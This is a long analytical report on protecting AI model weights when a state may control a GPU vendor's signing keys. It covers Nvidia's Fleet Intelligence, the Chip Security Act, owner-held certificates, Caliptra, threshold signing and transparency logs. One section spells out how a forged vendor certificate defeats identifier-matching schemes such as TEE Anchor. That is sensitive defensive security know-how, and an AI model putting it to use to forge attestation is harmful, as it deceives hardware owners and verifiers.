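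Nvidia now offers this kind of monitoring as Fleet Intelligence, a free service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on its servers to collect data on each GPU's temperature, power use and errors, which Nvidia's cloud displays. The agent's source code is public, and Nvidia describes it as read-only. TechSpot reports that the software can show where GPUs are but cannot disable them.

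The service also runs attestation through NRAS daily or on demand, which is more frequent than a single check at start-up, but the result still depends on Nvidia's keys. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, so it doesn't cover the H100s that, according to the New York Times, vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling in 2025.

Accounts differ on how much of the data the GPU signs. Nvidia mentions signatures only on the measurements, whereas CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) describes a signed package that also includes temperature, power use and network delay. A smuggler who controls the server could falsify any reading the GPU hasn't signed.

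On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

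The new rule weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025. The agent is still software whose code an operator can read, but it is no longer optional for these companies. It adds a regular record of which GPUs are where to the customer data Nvidia already collects through NRAS, though it doesn't give Nvidia a way to read weights.

A vice president at a US hardware supplier that sells in Malaysia told Martin that extra safeguards could help exclude smugglers, but worried about slowing honest customers and "vilifying an entire region".

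### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve the Chip Security Act. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, argued that the export-control agency couldn't keep up with the scale of smuggling without location checks.

Reports differed on what the committee had approved. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a lighter version that did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. That version would accept some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from another House committee, said the bill required location verification.

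Pressure on Nvidia grew in November 2026 after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The reports are about smuggling and China's access to GPUs and do not mention Nvidia's signing keys.

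By then the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. In early December the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final package. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass the package.

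Eastland describes the December version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence now looks like it could meet the requirement, but the commerce department would decide what qualifies. Operators could at least read the code if the department accepts software that runs outside the GPU, but if it requires firmware, they would have to rely on Nvidia's signature for that as well.

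## Keys and certificates controlled by the GPU's owner

A state that has obtained Nvidia's certifying keys, by theft or legal order, can vouch for any GPU. It can't do so in the name of the company that bought the GPU unless it also controls that company's key. In several designs, the owner uses such a key to sign a certificate for each machine it installs, and the verifier checks this certificate alongside the vendor's or instead of it.

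### Customer certificates in Nvidia's products

Nvidia already lets customers install their own certificate chains on BlueField-3, its processor for network traffic. The device stores the chains in numbered slots, and whoever requests a report chooses the slot. Slot 0 holds Nvidia's chain and additional slots can hold customers' chains, according to Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. A data centre can therefore check these processors against its own root certificate. The external root-of-trust chips do not offer this choice, according to Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

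It is unclear whether Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have slots for customer certificates. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises attestation on all three generations, and the certificate chain that Gu and colleagues traced on an H100 leads to Nvidia's root certificate. A buyer who needs a slot should get written confirmation from Nvidia that the exact product has one.

The owner's certificate doesn't have to be stored on the GPU, however. A key broker could keep a copy in its own database and look it up when a report arrives. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, treats storing the certificate on the device as the most practical option in many cases but not the only one.

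The draft describes an operator that receives a device, checks the vendor's certificate, and then issues its own certificate for one of the device's keys. The operator has to trust the vendor's certificates only on that day. If someone steals the vendor's keys a year later, verifiers that use the operator's root can still rely on reports from devices the operator certified before the theft.

A device normally asks for a certificate by sending its public key in a request signed with the matching private key. The signature proves that someone holds the private key, but not that the key is inside a particular chip. The Open Compute Project's unfinished specification therefore has the device sign the whole request again with an attestation key that the operator can already check, and include a fresh 32-byte nonce. The specification still lacks the parts on finding out which keys a device has,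 installing the certificates, and confidential computing.

### Endorsing a chip by its identifier

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simpler kind of endorsement, prompted by the physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors. Every recent server processor with confidential computing has a unique identifier. When an organisation installs a machine, its administrator checks the vendor's certificate or a signed report, extracts the identifier, and signs it with a key that chains to the organisation's own root.

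A verifier later runs the ordinary attestation check and adds a comparison. If *i*<sub>V</sub> is the identifier in the vendor-backed evidence and *i*<sub>O</sub> is the one in the organisation's certificate, the machine passes only if

*i*<sub>V</sub> = *i*<sub>O</sub>

An attacker could extract a key from an Intel server in a private laboratory and use it to forge a report. The comparison would fail because Intel's certificate links that key to the laboratory server's identifier, which the organisation never signed.

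In Sakurai's measurements, the extra check took only 5.2 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and 5.5 milliseconds on Intel's SGX. This added 36% to the TDX check, which ran on a local computer, but only 4.5% to the SGX check, because a remote service did the ordinary verification. Issuing a certificate took about 6 to 7 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate without waiting for the vendor.

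TEE Anchor covers processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, but not GPUs. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. TEE Anchor also still requires trust in the vendor, because the verifier relies on the vendor's statement about which key belongs to which identifier.

Other schemes connect a machine with its operator in different ways. The descriptions of AMD's scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) and Proof of Cloud come from Sakurai, who presents TEE Anchor as an improvement on these schemes.

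| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What they vouch for | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The processor's identifier | Intel, AMD and Arm processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner, or someone signing for it | The processor's identifier | Intel processors |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | A signing key specific to that company | AMD processors |
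| DCEA | The cloud company | A key in a security chip (TPM) or a virtual version of one | Machines with a suitable TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | The processor's identifier and location | Machines that members have checked |

Intel's scheme is the most similar to TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) separates the owner from the party that signs, so a cloud company can use a provisioning service. The weight owner then has to decide whose signatures to accept. The draft has no way to revoke an individual endorsement before its set expiry date. Intel's tool sets a five-year lifetime by default, which is a long time if someone steals the server or buys it second-hand. Resetting the processor when it changes hands solves this by giving it a new identifier that doesn't match the old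 endorsement.

VLEK ties a report to a cloud company without giving that company control of the root. AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered company, derives the signing key from it, and certifies that key. A state with access to those seeds could presumably derive the same keys, so the scheme offers little protection against a compromise of AMD.

In DCEA, the processor's report authenticates a key in a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Someone with a false processor certificate would also need a signature from a certified TPM. DCEA makes the system more complicated and introduces its own vulnerabilities. It also adds about 300 milliseconds for a signed report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. Proof of Cloud requires much more of its participants. A member may have to visit the machine in person, and the result goes into a shared register that nobody can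 edit unnoticed.

### How a false vendor certificate passes the match

These proposals assume an attacker who has broken into one machine, but an attacker with the vendor's certifying key can defeat the comparison of identifiers. This claim is a deduction from TEE Anchor's published design, not an experimental result.

Let *i* be the identifier of a processor that the organisation has endorsed, and let (*d*, *D*) be that processor's real private and public keys. The attacker proceeds as follows:

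1. They copy *i* from the organisation's certificate, which the organisation publishes so that verifiers can use it.
2. They generate a new key pair (*d*′, *D*′) on an ordinary computer.
3. They use the vendor's certifying key to sign a certificate that says *D*′ belongs to the processor with identifier *i*.
4. They write a report with good measurements and sign it with *d*′.

The verifier accepts a machine that the organisation has never seen, because the vendor's chain and the report's signature are valid and *i* in the vendor's certificate equals *i* in the organisation's. An attacker who can write the vendor's certificate can tie any key to any identifier. Sakurai's argument that a stolen key can't defeat the scheme doesn't cover this attacker, because it relies on that certificate to tie each key to its chip's identifier. POE and Proof of Cloud also depend on identifiers, so the same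 reasoning applies to them.

The attack fails if the organisation has signed *D* as well as *i*, because the verifier can see that

*D*′ ≠ *D*

and the attacker, who doesn't know *d*, can't sign as the real processor.

TEE Anchor's certificates contain a public key because the standard certificate format requires one, but the verifier ignores it. A dummy key would work equally well. Sakurai decided against endorsing the key itself because a processor's attestation keys change with every security update, so the organisation would have to replace all its certificates each time. Generating them would be quick, since 10,000 certificates at 7 milliseconds each would take 70 seconds. But the organisation would also have to establish again that each new key belongs to the right chip. If it relied on the vendor's certificate for that, each update would give a state inside the vendor a new opportunity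 to interfere.

Recording keys works better with the H100, because its device identity key stays the same when the firmware changes. An owner can record the public half once and keep using it until the GPU fails.

### Recording a GPU's key when it arrives

The GPU already sends its device identity certificate to anyone who requests a report, so recording the key needs no new hardware. A careful owner might do it like this:

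1. Attach the new GPU directly to a computer that the owner controls, with no outside network connection in between.
2. Send a nonce and run the ordinary checks on the report, the certificate chain and the revocation status, using a local verifier.
3. Copy the public key *D* from the device identity certificate and sign it with the owner's key.
4. Configure the key broker to accept an attestation key only if a listed *D* has certified it.

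Step 2 is the weak point because it relies on Nvidia's certificates. A state that already had the certifying key could send the owner a tampered board whose key it knew. The Open Compute Project notes that an operator may be able to use other signals to establish that a device is genuine. For a GPU, these might include the delivery records, the board's serial number, and a test of whether the board calculates as fast as a real one. A local verifier is necessary because the verdict from Nvidia's cloud service doesn't contain the public key.

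The procedure also depends on who owns the GPUs. In the first section's example, the cloud company owns the GPUs and the developer owns the weights. If the cloud company signs the list, the developer has to trust the cloud company, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. A corrupt administrator with access to the signing key could add an emulated GPU to the list.

The Open Compute Project allows for this by letting a device have several certificate owners, so the operator and a tenant can each certify it under separate roots. A tenant would usually have to enrol the GPU over a connection that the cloud company controls. If an attacker with a false Nvidia certificate had already put an emulator on that connection, the tenant would enrol the emulator instead of the GPU. To avoid this, a developer that rents a cluster for several years could reasonably send its own staff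 to record the keys.

Adding a second root can make security worse if the verifier accepts a certificate from either one. Let *v* be the probability that an attacker can use the vendor's certifying key, and *o* the probability that they can use the owner's. If both are small and the two events are independent, the probability that the attacker can certify a false GPU is approximately:

| Verifier's rule | Probability |
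|---|---|
| Accept the vendor's root only | *v* |
| Accept either root | *v* + *o* |
| Accept the owner's root only | *o* |
| Require both | *v* × *o* |

With *v* = 1% and *o* = 2%, accepting either root gives about 3%, while requiring both gives 0.02%. These numbers are illustrative. A smaller company will often protect its keys less well than Nvidia does, so replacing Nvidia's root entirely could be a mistake. The 0.02% figure assumes the two events are independent, which they aren't if one government has legal authority over both companies.

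If verifiers require both the owner's root and Nvidia's, revoking Nvidia's certificates would stop the owner's machines, whether a state had ordered the revocation or an honest Nvidia was responding to a theft. The Open Compute Project envisages verifiers that check the owner's root instead of the vendor's, which keeps existing machines working in both cases. An owner could require both roots in normal operation and prepare a documented procedure, with several people's approval, for dropping the vendor's root in an emergency.

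### What a recorded key can't stop

A list of known keys doesn't stop a state that has a copy of a listed GPU's fused secret or has altered the silicon. Signed malicious firmware on a real GPU also gets past the list, but the owner can also keep its own list of approved measurements and refuse any others, even if Nvidia's manifests allow them. If the firmware reports false measurements, an owner that recorded the attestation key *AK* along with *D* should still notice the change, because *AK* on the H100 depends on the firmware's hash.

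When an owner certifies a key that depends on some firmware, the certificate stops working as soon as that firmware changes, even if nobody compares any measurements. The Open Compute Project calls this implicit attestation. The certificate works again if someone reinstalls the old version, so an owner that finds a flaw in the firmware must revoke the certificate as well as updating the firmware. Every legitimate update requires a new certificate, so an owner could end up certifying a backdoor that arrives in an update.

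### Adding the owner's own secret to the chip

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors, is meant to reduce some of this dependence on the vendor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, lists the specification, the firmware and the code that describes the circuits among the project's public material. Outside reviewers have audited the design under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. scheme.

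A chip with Caliptra has a secret *s* from manufacturing, like the H100. It also has a separate set of fuses for a second secret *e*, called field entropy, which the owner can program after delivery. In outline, the chip produces two identities:

(*d*₁, *D*₁) = Derive(*s*)

(*d*₂, *D*₂) = Derive(*s*, *e*)

The vendor certifies *D*₁ and the owner certifies *D*₂. A state with a copy of *s* can calculate *d*₁ and impersonate the chip to anyone who relies on the vendor's certificate. But it can't calculate *d*₂ without *e*. The CHIPS Alliance developer documentation specifies 256 bits of fuses for *e*, which is far too many to guess. The Open Compute Project recommends certifying the second identity to protect against someone who has extracted *s* from a chip in the supply chain.

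The owner has to choose *e* at random, use a trusted computer to program it into the fuses, and destroy any other copy. If the server's manufacturer or the vendor's own software does this instead, the vendor may learn *e*. The fuses also have to keep *e* secret, which depends on the silicon.

Caliptra can also involve the owner in approving firmware. The presentation lists both "vendor secure boot" and "owner authorization" among its features, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced a version that supports transferring a chip to a new owner who endorses its code. If *pk*<sub>V</sub> and *pk*<sub>O</sub> are the vendor's and the owner's public keys, the chip would run firmware *F* only if

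Verify(*pk*<sub>V</sub>, *F*, *s*<sub>V</sub>) = Verify(*pk*<sub>O</sub>, *F*, *s*<sub>O</sub>) = "yes"

where *s*<sub>V</sub> and *s*<sub>O</sub> are their signatures. This would stop an accomplice at the cloud company from installing malicious firmware signed with a stolen vendor key, because the owner hasn't signed it. It helps much less against a backdoor in an ordinary update, which the owner would probably sign too, but the owner chooses when to sign. It could wait a month, compare the file's hash with what other customers received, and ask a reviewer to examine it.

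The open part of the chip may be small. In one arrangement in the CHIPS Alliance presentation, the chipmaker's own root of trust starts at the same time as Caliptra and sends it measurements to record. Caliptra would then sign whatever measurements the closed part of the chip sent. Newer versions of Caliptra can load the chipmaker's firmware themselves, which gives them more control, but a GPU contains several other processors that customers would still have to trust. Publishing the circuit code also does not prove that the factory built those circuits.

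OpenTitan, another open design, is a root of trust in a separate chip. It distinguishes between the chip's maker, called the creator, and its owner. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the Creator Identity attests to the physical device, its read-only code and its permanent settings. The chip generates a new Owner Identity when its ownership changes or when a tag tied to the owner's start-up software changes.

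The Creator Identity endorses the Owner Identity, and the owner can add an endorsement from its own certificate system. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* expects an owner that does this to keep a record of which Owner Identity belongs to each Creator Identity, so that the owner can respond when the creator revokes a certificate.

The chip's creator may still help decide who counts as the owner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* requires either the creator or the previous owner, depending on the arrangement, to endorse a new owner's keys. A state with the creator's endorsement key might therefore be able to transfer a chip to itself if it could also start the transfer on the device. The transfer would produce a new Owner Identity, so a verifier that had recorded the old one should reject the chip. To exclude the creator from later transfers, an owner would need the arrangement in which only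 the previous owner can endorse new keys.

The effect of each measure depends on which of the vendor's powers the attacker has. These effects follow from the designs, provided the owner's keys are safe.

| Attacker's method | Endorsed identifier | Recorded device key | Recorded key that includes the owner's secret | Owner approval of firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key extracted from a machine elsewhere | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
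| False certificate from the vendor's key | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Vendor's copy of the chip's secret | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Signed malicious firmware that an accomplice installs | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the key depends on that firmware | Stops it |
| Malicious firmware in an ordinary update | No effect | No effect | No effect once the owner certifies the update | Stops it only if the owner detects the problem |
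| Altered silicon | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Which accelerators contain these designs

No chipmaker appears to have publicly identified an AI accelerator on sale in 2026 that contains Caliptra. Google (2024) says Caliptra helps secure the firmware on processors "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" in its infrastructure, but doesn't name a model. Google's (2025) presentation on its Ironwood TPU lists an integrated root of trust but doesn't identify it as Caliptra.

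AMD and Nvidia both helped found Caliptra, but that isn't evidence that their GPUs use it. AMD's launch announcement for the MI400 series (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not Caliptra or owner certificates. A weight owner who wants these features should ask the vendor whether the chip has Caliptra, which version it is, and whether the customer can program the field-entropy fuses. A vendor could include Caliptra in a chip but leave the owner's features switched off.

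OpenTitan is already in use in a different part of the server. Google links it to its Titan chips, which sit between a machine's stored firmware and main components such as the CPU. The chips can establish that Google's servers start with approved code, but they aren't inside the GPU and can't measure what happens there. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, they create a strong identity for each machine and check its firmware at start-up and during updates. Google owns those machines, so this is a working example of an owner with its own root of trust. It is less helpful to Google's customers, who would have to trust Google as creator, owner and operator.

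A chip with an open design still needs someone to certify its first identity. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains that factory equipment programs the chip's secret and the hash of the firmware-signing key, then gets a certificate request from Caliptra. A hardware security module checks the request and issues the certificate. According to the Open Compute Project, a device ordinarily arrives with an identity that its vendor has endorsed. For an Nvidia GPU with Caliptra, the vendor would presumably still be Nvidia. The owner can stop relying on this certificate after enrolment, but has no equally convenient way to identify the chip when it first arrives.

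### Recognising a GPU by its timing

A chip's physical behaviour might provide some evidence of its identity without a vendor key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests this on five rented Nvidia GPUs, and also uses network delays to check location.

A GPU has many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, at different distances from each part of its memory. A small program runs on each unit and counts the clock cycles it takes to read from different parts of memory. An owner can record the resulting table of delays as the GPU's fingerprint.

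The fingerprint barely changed during a six-hour run at full load on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Across 358 measurements, the delay for a typical unit varied by 0.09 cycles, about 0.025% of the average. The researchers also compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. After they removed differences in overall speed, a simple classifier correctly identified which GPU each of the 358 units was on.

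The same method can show what type of GPU a customer has rented, so a cloud company that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would be easy to catch. The H200's units fall into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's part of the memory system takes 31 cycles longer. The B200 contains two pieces of silicon with 74 units each, and crossing between them takes 30 cycles. The older V100 has no such division.

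The study is much weaker evidence that an owner could tell one H100 from another. The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are different products, with 170 and 188 units and different amounts of memory, so their delays should differ. The researchers didn't test two GPUs of the same model and rely on earlier work for the claim that such GPUs can be told apart. A useful test would measure hundreds of identical GPUs, repeat the measurements after months of use, and report how often the method confused two of them.

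Even a fingerprint unique to each GPU would not work like a signature. To sign a fresh nonce, a device needs a secret that an observer can't copy. Anyone who runs the timing program on a GPU learns its table of delays, and an emulator could return those numbers with a little random variation. The researchers argue that a substitute GPU wouldn't reproduce the right fingerprint. This is persuasive if the substitute actually runs the timing program, but malicious firmware or an emulator could fake the output. They also state that their method doesn't prove firmware integrity or replace vendor attestation where that is available.

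Timing could still be useful when an owner records a GPU's key, since it doesn't rely on the certificate the owner is trying to check. An emulator running on an ordinary processor would have to perform the GPU's calculations and imitate its delays, and would probably be far too slow. But a tampered board with a real GPU behind it could pass both tests.

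## Dividing the vendor's authority among several parties

An owner that keeps its own list of GPUs still depends on Nvidia's certificate when each GPU arrives, and on Nvidia's signature for every firmware update. A state that controls Nvidia can abuse both. Several designs would require other organisations to take part before anyone could certify a GPU or approve its firmware.

### Signing with a divided key

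In threshold signing, *n* organisations each hold a share of one private key, and any *m* of them can sign together. Any smaller group learns nothing about the key and can't sign.

The shares usually come from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to use a key *k*. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, which define the curve

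*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* + *bx*²

Holder number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). Three points determine the curve, and with it *k* = *f*(0). Two points fit a different curve for every possible *k*, so two holders know no more than an outsider. (The real scheme does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

The holders never have to bring their shares together. In the BLS digital signature scheme, the signature on firmware *F* is, in simplified form, *H*(*F*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Each holder calculates *H*(*F*)<sup>*f*(*i*)</sup>, and anyone can combine three of these results into the finished signature without learning *k*. A GPU would check it against a single public key, as it does now.

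Threshold methods also exist for older signature types, so Nvidia might be able to divide the keys that its existing GPUs recognise. But each of those keys has already existed in one piece, and Nvidia couldn't prove that no copy remains. The holders could avoid this problem by jointly generating a new key, which never has to exist in one piece.

A patient state could steal one share a year and have three after three years. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a known defence, in which the holders regularly refresh their shares. In effect, they add a random curve *g* with *g*(0) = 0 to the old curve. The key stays the same, but a share from last year can no longer be combined with this year's shares.

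A simpler design gives every organisation its own complete key and has the chip count signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this. The chip hashes the firmware, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the update once a set number, *k*, of the *n* authorised parties have validly signed it. The signatures show who approved each update, but the design needs new chips or at least new start-up code.

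Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the list of signers or the number required. That helps when a signer goes out of business, but it also lets a state that gathers enough signatures even once rewrite the rules in its favour.

### What the other signers could check

A second signature adds little if the second organisation signs whatever Nvidia sends. The value of sharing signing authority depends on what the other signers can check for themselves, which varies with what Nvidia is signing.

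| Signed item | How often | What another signer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | Throughout production | That the key came from the production line, and that certificates don't outnumber chips |
| Firmware | Each release | The source code, and whether it compiles to exactly this file |
| Reference manifests | Each release | That the hashes match firmware it has already approved |
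| Revocation answers | At least daily | That the vendor or another signer has not reported the certificate as compromised |

Manifests are the easiest for a signer to check. A signer that has approved firmware *F* can calculate the hash *H*(*F*) itself and refuse any manifest that lists a different hash, including that of an old version with known flaws. Firmware is harder to check because the signer needs the source code, skilled reviewers and a reproducible build.

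Device certificates are harder still, because a fake GPU's key looks exactly like a real one's. The other signers would need their own staff or equipment at the factory to see where each key came from. Otherwise, a state that had compelled Nvidia could submit a false request and get honest signers to approve it.

### The odds, and the cost of refusal

Suppose that three of five organisations must sign, and that a state has a 10% chance of compromising each one, independently of the others. It can forge a signature if it compromises at least three, which has the probability

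10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

With one signer it would be 0.1, so sharing the key makes forgery about 12 times less likely. Now add a 5% chance of a single fault that exposes all five:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

Dividing the vendor's authority among five parties loses most of its benefit if a single fault can affect all five. Such a fault could be a flaw in a signing module that all five bought from the same maker, or a law that binds all five because they are headquartered in the same country.

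The drawback of sharing signing authority is that signers can refuse. If three of five must sign, three refusals block an update, even an urgent patch for a flaw that a state is already exploiting. The last column below assumes that each organisation independently has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable. All these figures are illustrative.

| Signatures needed | Forgery, independent signers | Forgery, with the shared fault | Refusals that block an update | Probability of a block |
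|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 3 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.41 |

If signers can share a fault, raising the requirement from three signatures to four hardly reduces the risk of forgery but makes a blocked patch almost ten times as likely. Choosing signers that are less alike would help more. Under a three-of-five rule, no country should have authority over three signers, because it could then both forge and block, so the five must come from at least three countries.

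An emergency rule could reduce the damage from refusals. For example, any two signers might be able to withdraw approval from a flawed firmware version, while approving a new one would still require three. Customers would then have to stop using the flawed version before a replacement existed, and some would have to stop work.

### The DNS root key ceremonies

A chain of signatures protects the entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Since 2010, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the directory, has used the key at the top of that chain in public ceremonies, normally four times a year.

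ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States. At each site, seven internet community volunteers from various countries control access to the smartcards that activate a module, and at least three of them must take part. ICANN follows a published script, streams the ceremony and releases the recordings and logs.

This is shared control of a machine, not threshold signing, because each module contains the whole key. But it shows that an organisation can divide control over a critical key for more than fifteen years and let strangers watch. Nvidia could hold similar ceremonies for its root and model keys, which it presumably needs only rarely.

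The ceremonies also have limits that would carry over to GPUs. Each ceremony authorises lower keys for about three months, and one American company, Verisign, does the daily signing with them. Nvidia's provisioner keys have a similar place in its chain, and DigiNotar's intruder did his damage with keys in daily use. Both ceremony sites are also under one country's law, so the volunteers' different nationalities don't protect the equipment from a court order.

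Emergencies can also weaken the separation. When the pandemic stopped people from travelling in April 2020, some volunteers sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three. This kept the domain name system working, but for a time one organisation had everything it needed to use the root key.

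A ceremony for every GPU would be impossible, but the signers could approve a whole batch at once. The factory would collect the batch's public keys, hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained. The signers would approve that hash, and each GPU would carry the intermediate hashes that connect its key to it, at most 14 for a batch of 10,000 GPUs. The signers could also compare the number of keys in the batch with the number of chips that left the production line.

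### Public logs

Another approach lets Nvidia sign alone but requires it to publish what it signs in a transparency log. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove them without detection. The log uses the same tree of hashes, so a proof of about 20 hashes can show that an item is among a million entries, and a similar proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

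A key broker could refuse any certificate, manifest or firmware version that came without proof that it appears in a public log. A state that wanted to deceive one customer with a false manifest would then have to publish that manifest where everyone could find it. The log's operator might try to show that customer a different version of the log, so customers need outside witnesses, preferably in several countries, that sign the log's latest hash and refuse to sign two conflicting ones.

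Websites already work much this way. After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Since 2018, Chrome has required evidence that new certificates were logged.

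But a log is useful only if somebody reads it. In September 2025 people noticed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had been issuing certificates since February 2024 for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them.

GPU certificates would be harder to monitor than web certificates. Google can recognise a false certificate because it contains Google's name, whereas a GPU certificate contains a key and an identifier that mean nothing to most readers. If Nvidia published its production figures, outsiders could compare them with the total number of certificates. An owner could also look for a second certificate with the identifier of one of its own GPUs, which would expose the attack in which a state ties a new key to an identifier the owner has already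 endorsed. A certificate for an invented GPU with an invented identifier would probably go unnoticed.

Manifests and firmware are better suited to logging because there are few of them and each should correspond to a release, so an unexplained entry would stand out. The entry preserves the hash, and reviewers can ask Nvidia for the matching file, but the entry can't show that the firmware is safe.

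Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses Apple's servers to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the measurements of each production version of the server software in a transparency log, and a user's device sends data only to a server that attests that it is running a listed version. Apple also releases the software images so that researchers can inspect them, and it pays for reports of serious flaws.

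Apple checks the hardware in ways that a log alone would not. Apple says that staff photograph server components in high resolution before sealing each machine, several teams check the records, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's key only after these steps. The observer therefore sees part of the certification, but Apple still designs the chip, signs the software and issues the certificate.

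Discovery may come too late for a weight owner, who can't take back a key that the broker has released. An owner could require items to have been in the log for 30 days, which gives people reading the log time to object. But the owner would then have to leave known flaws unpatched for a month or make exceptions for urgent updates, and a state would present its backdoor as an urgent update.

### Independent verifiers

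Organisations other than the vendor can also take over the last step, deciding whether a GPU passes attestation. Veraison and Trustee are open-source verifiers that a weight owner can run itself or ask an outside company to run. If the owner requires two verifiers written by different developers to approve the GPU, a state has to corrupt both to turn a failed check into a pass.

A verifier needs separate code to read reports from each type of hardware, and the existing verifiers Veraison and Trustee load that code as plugins. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that these plugins run directly on the verifier and process files that an attacker may have written, so a bug or backdoor in one plugin can corrupt the results for every type of hardware.

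TrustMee isolates the code that checks attestation reports. The machine under test supplies the checking program, or identifies where to find it, and the verifier runs it in a sandbox, an environment that isolates it from everything else. The verifier's signed result includes the program's hash and, if the program is signed, the signer's key, so a weight owner can accept only results from a particular reviewed program. The TrustMee team built such programs for AMD and Intel processors, but not for GPUs. With hardware-accelerated cryptography, the design added less than 3 milliseconds to the checking of AMD reports.

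In this design, the hardware vendor normally writes and signs the checking program. For an Nvidia GPU, the weight owner would therefore be running Nvidia's code again, but in a form the owner could examine and lock against changes.

Using several independent verifiers can protect against one that gives a false verdict, but it doesn't help when the vendor's endorsement is itself false. If a state has used Nvidia's key to certify an emulated GPU, honest verifiers such as Intel Trust Authority will all follow the certificate chain to Nvidia's root and wrongly accept the GPU as genuine.

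### Spreading a secret over several vendors' chips

An owner who doesn't fully trust any single vendor can split a secret among machines from several, so that breaking one vendor's protection reveals only one share. The messaging service Signal does this for account recovery. According to Xu and colleagues, it splits each user's secret among protected environments from Intel, AMD and Amazon, hosted in different companies' clouds.

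Xu and colleagues' TeeDAO extends this to services that run for years. A committee of servers holds the shares and votes to admit or remove members based on attestation reports and the vendors' lists of revoked hardware. The servers refresh the shares when the membership changes. They can sign or compute with the secret without assembling it, so the committee could act as the key broker or hold the divided keys of a shared certificate authority.

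The security argument assumes that flaws in different vendors' hardware are unrelated. The TEE.fail attack is evidence against this, because the same method of watching memory worked on both Intel and AMD processors. TeeDAO also accepts each vendor's root certificate and revocation list. Someone with Intel's certifying key could therefore pass off fake servers as genuine Intel ones, although Intel machines alone shouldn't be able to outvote a committee with a good mix of vendors.

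In this design, the committee needs servers from at least four vendors to survive the compromise of any one vendor. A committee of 3*t* + 1 servers tolerates *t* compromised ones, so it can include at most *t* from each vendor. Three vendors could therefore supply only 3*t* servers, one fewer than the committee needs.

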